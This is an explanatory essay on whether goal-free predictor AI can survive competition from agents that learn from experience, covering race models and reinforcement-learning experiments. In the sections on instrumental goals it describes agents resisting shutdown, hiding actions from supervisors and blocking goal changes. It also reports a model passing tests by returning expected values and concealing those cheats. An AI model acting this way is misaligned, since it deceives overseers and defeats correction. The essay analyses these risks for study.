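# Whether goal-free AI can survive competition from agents that learn from experience

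## Goal-free systems and agents that learn from experience

A goal-free AI system is one that nobody has trained or set up to bring about particular states of the world. The usual example is a weather model, which estimates the chance of rain tomorrow. Nothing in its design favours a wet day over a dry one. An experience-driven agent, by contrast, acts, observes the results, and changes its behaviour to get more of whatever its designers have chosen to reward.

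Some researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, regard goal-free systems as safer. Others, including David Silver and Richard Sutton, who are leading researchers in trial-and-error learning, expect agents that learn from experience to become far more capable. Both groups could be right, in which case a company or army that chose the safer systems would fall behind rivals that did not. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap in capability, which varies with the systems being compared. Products built on language models compete very well at present, but this doesn't show that goal-free systems can, because developers usually give those products further training that rewards them for getting results.

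### From predicting text to learning on the job

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts.

A language model is first trained to predict human text. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token the human author wrote. This is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. To reduce the total penalty over a huge body of text, the network has to learn grammar, facts and habits of argument. The text already exists, so the network's outputs can't change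 the next token. A model at this stage is therefore a predictor in the strict sense that training never rewards it for what its outputs cause.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error. The model produces an action and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as maximising the expected total of discounted future rewards, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where each *r* is a reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In RL, the model's own behaviour affects both the data it learns from and the score it gets.

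The score can come from people's opinions or from results. In RL from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the reward favours the ones they prefer. In outcome training, the reward depends on whether the program passed its tests, the answer was correct or the task got done. A chatbot whose only RL is from human feedback has not been rewarded for completing tasks, but it isn't a pure predictor either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the person judging them.

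Developers now train all major general-purpose models with some form of reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, Bengio and Prunkl write in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training (the training stages after the initial text prediction) and to extra computation when models are used.

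A language model on its own only outputs text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that surrounds the model and does not change its weights. The scaffold sends the model a request and a list of tools, and the model outputs a command, such as a flight search. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the job is done or the scaffold reaches a step limit. The scaffold can also keep notes, or sample several answers from the model and check them against one another.

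Continual learning happens during use and lasts beyond a single session. A model with frozen weights does not do this by itself. Whatever it picks up in a conversation stays in its context, the text it processes at one time, and is lost afterwards unless the scaffold saves it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that people become useful in a job by learning the peculiarities of their own part of the world, and that the world is too big for anyone to teach all of these in advance. He also said that training a deep network on something new often damages what it had learned before, which is an obstacle for his own approach.

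### Four kinds of system

Booking a trip is enough to show the differences.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A predictor that only answers | A traveller asks which month is cheapest for flights from Vienna to Lisbon, reads the answer and books the flight herself |
| B | The same predictor in a scaffold, without outcome training | Software lets the predictor search for flights, fill in the form and pay |
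| C | A language model given outcome training, then frozen | Before release, the developer ran the model through thousands of practice bookings and rewarded every valid ticket |
| D | An agent that keeps learning from its own experience | The agent books real trips every day and adjusts after each missed connection, refund and complaint |

Suppose the hotel that all four kinds would pick has closed. Kind A keeps recommending it. Kind B gets an error on the booking page, and the model will probably propose another hotel on the next call, but the same error will occur for next week's customer. Kind C recovers more smoothly because it has learned from practice how booking pages fail. But if the developer rewarded only confirmed bookings, it may also have learned to accept any room it can book, however bad. Kind D stops recommending the hotel after one or two failures.

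The kinds also differ in where the goal is located. Only kind A can be goal-free as a whole system. Kind B has a goal, to book this trip, but it is written into the scaffold, where an engineer can read and change it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) want any agency a system needs to be in the scaffold, in code that people can audit. In kind C, outcome training has pushed the weights themselves towards results, and nobody can tell which results just by reading the weights. Kind D has the same difficulty, and its behaviour keeps changing after the last safety test.

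Kinds A, B and C are all predictor-based, meaning that their core first learned to predict human data. A predictor-based system may or may not have goals. Each later case is labeled with the kinds it compares, because a win for kind C over kind D would be good news for language models but would not be evidence that kind A can compete.

### The case for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) gives the fullest statement of the case for kind D. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Sutton had just won the 2024 Turing Award. They argue that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot go beyond them on many important topics. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that data does not include theorems nobody has proved yet. A fixed method of making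 synthetic data helps only until the model outgrows it. An agent that learns from its own actions avoids this limit because it generates better data as it gets stronger. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a theorem prover that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from experience to differ from today's assistants in four ways. First, while an assistant typically works in short episodes and carries little over from one to the next, these agents would learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years. They could also accept a short-term loss for a later gain. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices, for instance, could follow sleep and diet over many months and revise its advice.

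Actions and observations would also be grounded, or tied directly to the environment. Besides exchanging text with a user, an agent might operate a computer through the same screen a person uses, point a telescope, or run a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The argument depends mostly on grounded rewards. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper judges it in advance, and an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a recipe whose merit the expert fails to see. If people eat the cake and report how it tasted, the reward is grounded because it measures a consequence. Resting heart rate, exam results, profit and carbon dioxide levels can also be grounded rewards. One worry is that an agent maximizing a single number will be hard to steer. Silver and Sutton sketch a solution in which a second neural network converts a request such as "improve my fitness" into a mixture of heart rate, sleep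 and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then correct the mixture over time, so a little human feedback could direct a great deal of autonomous learning.

Lastly, the agents would reason in their own ways. A model that imitates human thinking also inherits human mistakes. If it had been trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem through animism. Silver and Sutton want agents to test inherited assumptions against what happens in the world. One way to do this is with a world model, an internal simulation that predicts, for example, how a user's sleep would change if the agent suggested joining a gym. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to discover more efficient ones through learning.

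This is a research programme with no new experiments. Most of the past successes it cites, in Go, chess and video games, took place in simulators with a clear score, and Silver and Sutton concede that those agents never progressed to open-ended problems. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* also notes that reinforcement learning has difficulty generalising to problems without a clear right answer. Part of the forecast has since been borne out, as developers no longer rely on imitation alone. But they have mostly built kind C, in which reinforcement learning is added to training on human text and stops at release. There is much less evidence for the lifelong stream.

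In a footnote to the essay, Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and they allow the adaptation to happen by any means, including in context, with no change to the weights. By that definition, a kind B travel model that reads an error message and tries another hotel is already doing reinforcement learning, and the lesson lasts if its scaffold saves a note for next week. Some scaffolded frozen models therefore count as agents that learn from experience, so if a kind B system with a good memory wins somewhere, both camps can claim the win. Sutton sounded stricter in the interview five months later. When Patel talked about holding on to context gained at work, Sutton replied that in continual learning "it just goes into the weights".

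### Goals, and the supposed benefit of lacking them

Sutton also told Patel that language models have no substantive goal, because predicting the next token does not influence what comes next. He granted that developers in some way give models that do mathematics the goal of finding a proof. By contrast, Bengio said in an interview recorded in April 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast, that learning to imitate people already instils implicit goals such as self-preservation. If he is right, an ordinary language model of kind A is not fully goal-free even before anyone rewards it.

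The safety argument for goal-free AI is that it would have no instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help with something else. Suppose an agent's only goal is to book as many trips as possible. It can't book any while switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps it reach that goal. So does getting more money and computing power, and preventing anyone from changing the goal. If its supervisors would object to any of this, hiding it from them helps too. Little of this reasoning is specific to booking trips, so Bengio and colleagues (2025) expect self-preservation and power-seeking to emerge in sufficiently intelligent agents with almost any goal, however harmless. A system without goals has no motive to deceive, gather resources or resist correction, because no state of the world counts as success for it.

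This claim is about motive, so it leaves other routes to harm open. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their 2026 safety argument misuse by people, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Such an agent is easy to build in principle. As the 2025 paper explains, a user can ask a predictor which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed the result back to the predictor and ask again.

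Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that non-human reasoning may be harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits in learning from experience. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change course, its users could correct a badly chosen reward step by step, and real-world trials take time, which might slow any runaway self-improvement. They add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment. Their disagreement with Bengio is about whether the agent would allow the correction. Adjusting a reward by trial and error works as long as the agent allows it, but according to the argument from instrumental goals, a capable enough agent would try to prevent it.

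## The argument that competition removes the safer system

If Bengio is right about safety, and Silver and Sutton are right about capability, competition may drive the safer system out of use. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. A system without goals is safer than one that has them. If this is false, nobody loses any safety when goal-free systems disappear.
2. Agents that learn from experience are more capable. If they aren't, buyers have no reason to prefer them.
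3. A scaffold cannot close the gap in capability without giving up the safety. If it can, developers can sell a system that is both safe and competitive, even though the bare predictor is weaker.
4. Companies and states reward capability and do not bear most of the harm. If they did bear it, a dangerous agent would usually be a bad purchase, and self-interest would protect the safer system.
5. No law or agreement stops them. If one does, agents may still be more capable, but nobody is free to exploit the advantage.

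Much of the argument is about the safety cost, or alignment tax, which is what a user gives up in performance, money or time by choosing the safer system. This differs from the capability gap, which is how much better one kind of system does a task than another at equal cost. A farmer who only wants tomorrow's chance of rain gives up nothing by using a weather model, even if an agent is much better at running a warehouse. The safety cost is negative if an agent makes expensive mistakes that the safer system avoids. It can also be higher than the capability gap suggests, because a goal-free system usually has to wait for a person to carry out or approve each action.

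### Tools and agents

The debate was under way by 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The software does not act to increase any quantity in the world, so tricking the driver would serve no goal.

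Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the result for a person, including the likely outcomes and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, illustrates the difference with a request to prevent human suffering. The calculation might produce two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everybody. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but a person using a tool could read both and reject the second.

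Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He answered that a programmer willing to do this would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to slow the project down to apply a theory of safe goals. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He therefore accepts that some developers will want to build agents, so the outcome depends on whether anyone can stop them (premise 5).

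He also treats choosing an agent as reckless, when it is often routine. Commenters on the post listed trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles, all of which act without human approval because people are too slow. Others pointed out that anyone who has a tool can easily turn it into an agent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a person asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources at hand. One of the most useful resources is the tool itself, so the best plan will often be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this covertly, by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. A commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't send a driver to Timbuktu when she asks the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a user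 can ask for a limited job and tell the system to stop. But stopping the calculation doesn't limit what the plan contains.

Armstrong's argument applies to software that searches for the highest-scoring plan. A weather model doesn't search for plans. However, a scaffold that uses a predictor to evaluate thousands of plans and keeps the one most likely to succeed is running the same kind of search, even though the predictor has no goals. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on how much planning a scaffold can do before the whole system becomes as dangerous as an agent.

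### Two advantages of agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, makes the fullest case that tools will lose to agents. Branwen argues that agents are better at acting and, separately, that they are better at learning and thinking.

The claim about acting is mostly about delay. Branwen uses Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed.

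As AI gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed to complete a task. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to find a flight and the traveller takes one minute to approve it. Approval is then a tenth of the total time, and few people would give it up to save a minute. If the next model finds the flight in 54 seconds, approval takes up more than half of the total, and a company that drops it can book trips twice as fast.

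People can also add mistakes. In advanced chess, where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the computer suggested moves and the human picked among them. From about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. He concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many copies failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to remain.

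An older form of his claim about learning appears in Karnofsky's critique, which quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, as arguing that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Branwen gives examples from machine learning. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute on a hard question, which examples to train on and which experiments to run, and in each case a good choice improves the result.

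Choosing what to test can greatly reduce the number of tests a system needs. To find an alloy's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range, a system needs roughly a thousand tests if it picks temperatures at random, but about ten if it chooses each test to halve the remaining range. Branwen cites theoretical results in which the number of examples needed falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. In other tasks, a system can learn almost nothing without choosing its actions. Random robot arm movements would include hardly any successful grips, so a robot has to try its best guess, observe the result and improve on it.

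Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can't be worse than a tool, since it can always match the tool by only answering questions. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. He also accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

If the claim about learning is right, even a buyer who only wants answers will get better ones from an agent. But many of Branwen's examples don't involve goals in the world. A network that decides how long to work on a picture has no more reason to resist being switched off than one that always takes the same time. Choosing data doesn't always require an agent either. Karnofsky had suggested that a tool could report which data it needed and why, and people could then collect it. This would work for ten tests on an alloy but not for a robot that needs millions of attempts. The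 case for premise 2 is therefore strongest where the useful data come only from acting in the world many times.

### Replies from Drexler and Barak

Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone needs a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating, designing or programming. One service would be developing new services. Automated research would produce better systems without any single system having to rewrite itself. Developers could sell agents as one product among many, but progress in AI would not depend on agents.

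Drexler thinks competition affects tactics and strategy differently. In missile guidance and financial trading, a moment's delay can mean a loss, so he expects people to hand control to AI. Strategic decisions leave more time and carry higher stakes. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose among them without losing much. For example, American nuclear planning has gone on for decades, even though the plans provide for an immediate strike. He expects senior officials to keep their authority, because each further decision they hand over adds risk and brings a smaller benefit.

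He doesn't expect a world without dangerous agents. He writes that so many people want to build a general agent that somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. His services may also have goals, since he allows developers to train them by reinforcement learning. He defends AI with limited tasks, much of which would be of kind B or C.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied to Branwen that agents and tools will specialise. He agreed that people will build agents and find them useful, but he thought training on fixed data to make predictions was very hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, went into text prediction, and the rest went into a light adapter that turned the predictor into a chatbot. On this view, an agent would get most of its intelligence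 from a large predictor with no agency of its own.

The figure is out of date, since developers now get a growing share of their gains from later stages of training. Even when it was accurate, it was weak evidence about goals, because a small amount of outcome training might be enough to make a large predictor pursue one. Barak's reply is a good reason to expect predictor-based systems to compete well, but it doesn't show that a system can stay goal-free once someone adds the adapter.

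Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that goal-free AI can survive this competition. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to their book about the dangers of superintelligence, they argue that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They point to Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem. Some users reported that it also hid these cheats in other files. Neither Anthropic nor its users wanted this, but the training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. Soares and Yudkowsky add that developers keep training models for longer and more independent work because customers want it.

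Soares goes further, arguing that an AI could hardly succeed at long, difficult tasks without behaving as though it wanted things. Critics expect most of the agency to come from the scaffold, which can prompt a model to plan, criticise the plan, act and review the result, while the model remains much like a tool. The two sides have not agreed on how to measure how much of the agency comes from each. The Claude example shows that training can produce unwanted behaviour in the kind of task the developer rewarded, but not that the model carries a lasting aim from one task to another, as Soares's stronger claim would require. If Soares is right, premise 3 holds for almost any useful system, because the training that makes a model good at long tasks would also give it goals.

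### How fast a market could switch

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how an advantage for agents could change a market. Suppose that goal-free systems begin with 90% of all use, so the ratio of goal-free to agentic use is 9 to 1. If agentic use gains on goal-free use at a yearly rate *s*, the ratio after *t* years is 9 × e^(−*st*).

If *s* is 1 a year, the odds after three years are 9 × e^(−3), or about 0.45 to 1, so the goal-free share falls from 90% to about 31%. It reaches 50% after 2.2 years. If *s* is only 0.1, reaching 50% takes about 22 years, which is long enough for a government to notice and respond. If the law makes companies pay for the damage their agents do, and this lowers *s* to −0.2, the goal-free share instead rises to about 94% after three years.

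The rate *s* depends on prices, delays, insurance and the risk of being sued as well as on the capability gap, so a very capable agent can still lose ground if its mistakes cost its owner enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect a positive *s* in a market left to itself. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Liability can reverse this only if the victim can find out who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay, which no company could do after a global catastrophe.

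Using a single value of *s* also leaves out differences between industries. Suppose half of all use is in industries where *s* is 1, the other half is in industries with strict liability where *s* is −0.2, and the halves stay the same size. After ten years, goal-free systems have almost none of the first half but over 98% of the second, or about 49% of all use. This is roughly the specialisation that Barak expects. It would do little for safety if the industries that switched were also the ones where an agent could do the most damage.

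### Why small gaps may matter more in war

A contest model is more suitable for war. Suppose two sides have strengths *a* and *b*, and the first side wins with probability *a*^*m*/(*a*^*m* + *b*^*m*). The exponent *m* describes how strongly the outcome depends on strength. At *m* = 0 each side has an even chance, and at very high values of *m* the stronger side almost always wins.

If the first side has a 20% advantage, its chance of winning at *m* = 1 is 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. At *m* = 10 it is about 86%, because 1.2 to the tenth power is about 6.2, and 6.2/7.2 is about 0.86. An army that accepted this disadvantage for the sake of safety would win about 45% of the time at *m* = 1 and 14% at *m* = 10. These numbers are also illustrative, since nobody knows the right value of *m* for a war between armies that use AI.

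Competition could well remove the safer system even if its rival is only slightly better, because small advantages add up over many engagements. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent engagements will win most of them about 84% of the time. A slight advantage in speed can also matter, if it lets an air defence system destroy its target before the target can fire.

Losing is also less serious in trade than in war. A company whose product is 20% worse can cut its price, find customers who care about safety, or copy its rival next year. It would be doing well with 45% of sales, whereas a country with a 45% chance of winning a war is in serious danger and may not get another try if it loses. However, this applies mainly to high-speed fighting, and Drexler's point about strategy still holds for decisions that a commander has hours or weeks to make.

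Fear of defeat could also change which risks officials will accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers a race in which the winner might gain a decisive advantage. Officials in such a race could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. Premise 4 would then be partly false, because they would suffer from the loss of control as much as anyone, but they might still race.

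### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race, with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1 (this *s* is not the market rate above). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

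A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if this is more than 1.

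With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5 with two teams, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk when no team knows any capabilities, about 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when they all know everyone's. In the last case, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is, and it cuts safety heavily when the lead is small. But when μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. Where teams know only their own capabilities, adding more teams can reduce the risk if μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is then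 unlikely to win.

In this model every team bears the harm, since a disaster leaves them all with nothing. They take the risk anyway because they also dislike losing. A company that feared a catastrophe as much as everyone else could therefore still abandon the safer system, so premise 4 is stronger than the argument needs.

In the model, it also matters a lot how much safety slows a team down, because a team that would gain little speed by skipping precautions doesn't skip them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring technologies that offer little reward for taking risks, and Bengio hopes that a predictor that stays competitive will have a similar effect. But the model is very simple. The teams choose only once, only the winner's safety matters, and no government can intervene.

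*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) later tested part of this reasoning on people. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending the game. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

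Contrary to the main prediction, players in the 90% group did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those in the 60% group. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often, though this result was less robust. The results fit the idea that fear of losing can drive a race even when players bear the harm themselves, as they did in this game. But the game was short and played between strangers, and the findings from the unplanned analysis still need a planned test.

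### Recent models, and whether agreements can hold

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so in the main scenario a slower race is safer. When the companies race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

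The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also adjusts the model so that companies choose the racing speed, so the results can't be used to predict how fast real companies will go. They are more useful for comparing policies. If each company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would also slow down, but by less.

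Gan attributes the race to both the prize for finishing first and the fact that each company bears only part of the harm it risks. The effect of removing one cause depends on whether the other is still present, so he averages over both orders of removal. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Laws that made companies pay for harm would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

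Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race. Gan's summary of its terms doesn't mention any restriction on goals or outcome training either. A rule that addressed the argument about goal-free systems would have to cover what companies build, rather than how fast they build it.

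Two other models from 2026 give more reason to hope for restraint without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that risk a disaster whenever their AI gets ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. It finds that when this risk rises steeply enough, pausing is stable and racing is not, because neither company gains by racing while the other waits. At intermediate levels, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and more patient companies both favour pausing.

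In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies that face a high risk of disaster relative to their profits would prefer to stop racing, but only if their rivals stop too. When they can't observe one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to give up. A promise to build only goal-free systems would be especially hard to check, because a company can turn a predictor into an agent by adding a scaffold or training it on outcomes, all on its own computers, where rivals can't see.

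## Experiments on the same model with and without outcome training

A developer who wants more from a predictor can build a scaffold around it, which gives kind B, or train it on outcomes, which gives kind C. Comparing commercial products doesn't reveal which helps more, because they also differ in size, data and price. The cleanest test is to train a copy of one model on outcomes and compare it with the original. Premise 3, that a scaffold cannot safely close the gap, depends on how much of the difference a scaffold around the original can make up, and on where the scaffold gets its instructions.

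### Many tries at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after outcome training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. During training, a program gave the model 1 point if its final answer was correct or its code passed the tests, and 0 otherwise. For mathematics they started with base models, which have only been trained to predict text. These came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. For programming and pictures they started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, so only the mathematics results compare a base model with its outcome-trained copy.

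To find out which problems a model can solve at all, the researchers let it try each one many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k tries is correct. To estimate it, they collected n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c correct ones. The estimate for one problem is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. If one answer out of four is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

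The reward-trained models did better with a single try, in some cases by nearly 30%, but the base models caught up and usually passed them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its reward-trained copy within 128 tries.

A hypothetical example shows how a base model can overtake its trained copy as the number of tries, k, increases. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each try. It scores 5% at k = 1 and 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, at k = 64. The trained copy has an 80% chance per try on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 48% at k = 1 and 60% at k = 64. The base model overtakes it at k = 18.

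The real changes were smaller. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single tries came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 tries came later.

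The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, one base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that its trained copy solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model missed, and the base model solved four that the trained model missed. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. This suggests that training made existing solutions more common without adding new ones, but they checked only two problems.

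Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. The researchers therefore read each model's reasoning on the hardest elementary problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

The paper's data don't fully support its conclusion that the base model sets the limit for the trained one. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, three matched or slightly outperformed the base model at 256 tries on the competition problems, and all six slightly outperformed it on an easier set. A model that fails 256 times might also succeed on the thousandth try, so no finite test can show that it is unable to solve a problem.

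Yue and colleagues attribute the pattern to the source of the training data. The model trains on its own answers, and because the space of possible text is so large, answers far from its usual ones are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. The programs that learned Go from scratch had far fewer possible moves to explore. By contrast, training on long solutions written by a stronger model raised the score however many tries the model was given. Yue and colleagues end by recommending richer interaction with an environment, citing Silver and Sutton's essay. Their results therefore count against one common form of outcome training but do not test kind D.

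### What the extra tries cost

A program that samples a base model 64 times and keeps a correct answer is a simple system of kind B. In the invented example it would easily beat the trained model, but it needs up to 64 times the computation. If a checker can stop the run at the first correct answer, the program averages about 19 tries. With only one try each, the trained model's success rate is 48% and the base model's is 5%.

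The program also needs a reliable way to recognise the correct answer. Researchers measuring pass@k already have the answer key. Tests can fill this role for some software, and a proof checker can for formal mathematics. Elsewhere, even a fairly good checker may not be enough. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the base model's answers, 5% are correct and another 9.5% are wrong but accepted, so the first accepted answer is right only about a third of the time.

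A vote among the 64 answers doesn't solve this, because the right answer would appear about three times on average, while a mistake the model makes on 10% of its tries would appear about six times. Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k measures the range of a model's abilities and not its practical value.

Some tasks also don't allow many tries. A travel system can search for flights 64 times, but it can't book 64 hotels and keep the one that turns out well. With outcome training, the model makes its failed attempts in a practice environment before release, which is worth more to a buyer when failures in use are expensive.

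### Whether training can extend what a model solves

Since Yue and colleagues released their paper in April 2025, other groups have looked for training methods that widen a model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the limit to a detail of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

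If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time, so it learns the least from the hardest problems.

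Cai and colleagues' remedy has three stages, which they repeat three times. First, they sample the model 256 times on each training problem to find which ones it solves rarely or never. They then choose ten problems that it solves only after many tries and ten that are slightly too hard for it, and briefly train it on a teacher's solutions to them. Finally, they apply ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

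The new training raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the original models left 538 problems unsolved. The new training made 226 of these solvable, but 350 problems were unsolved afterwards, so the models must have lost the ability to solve 38 others.

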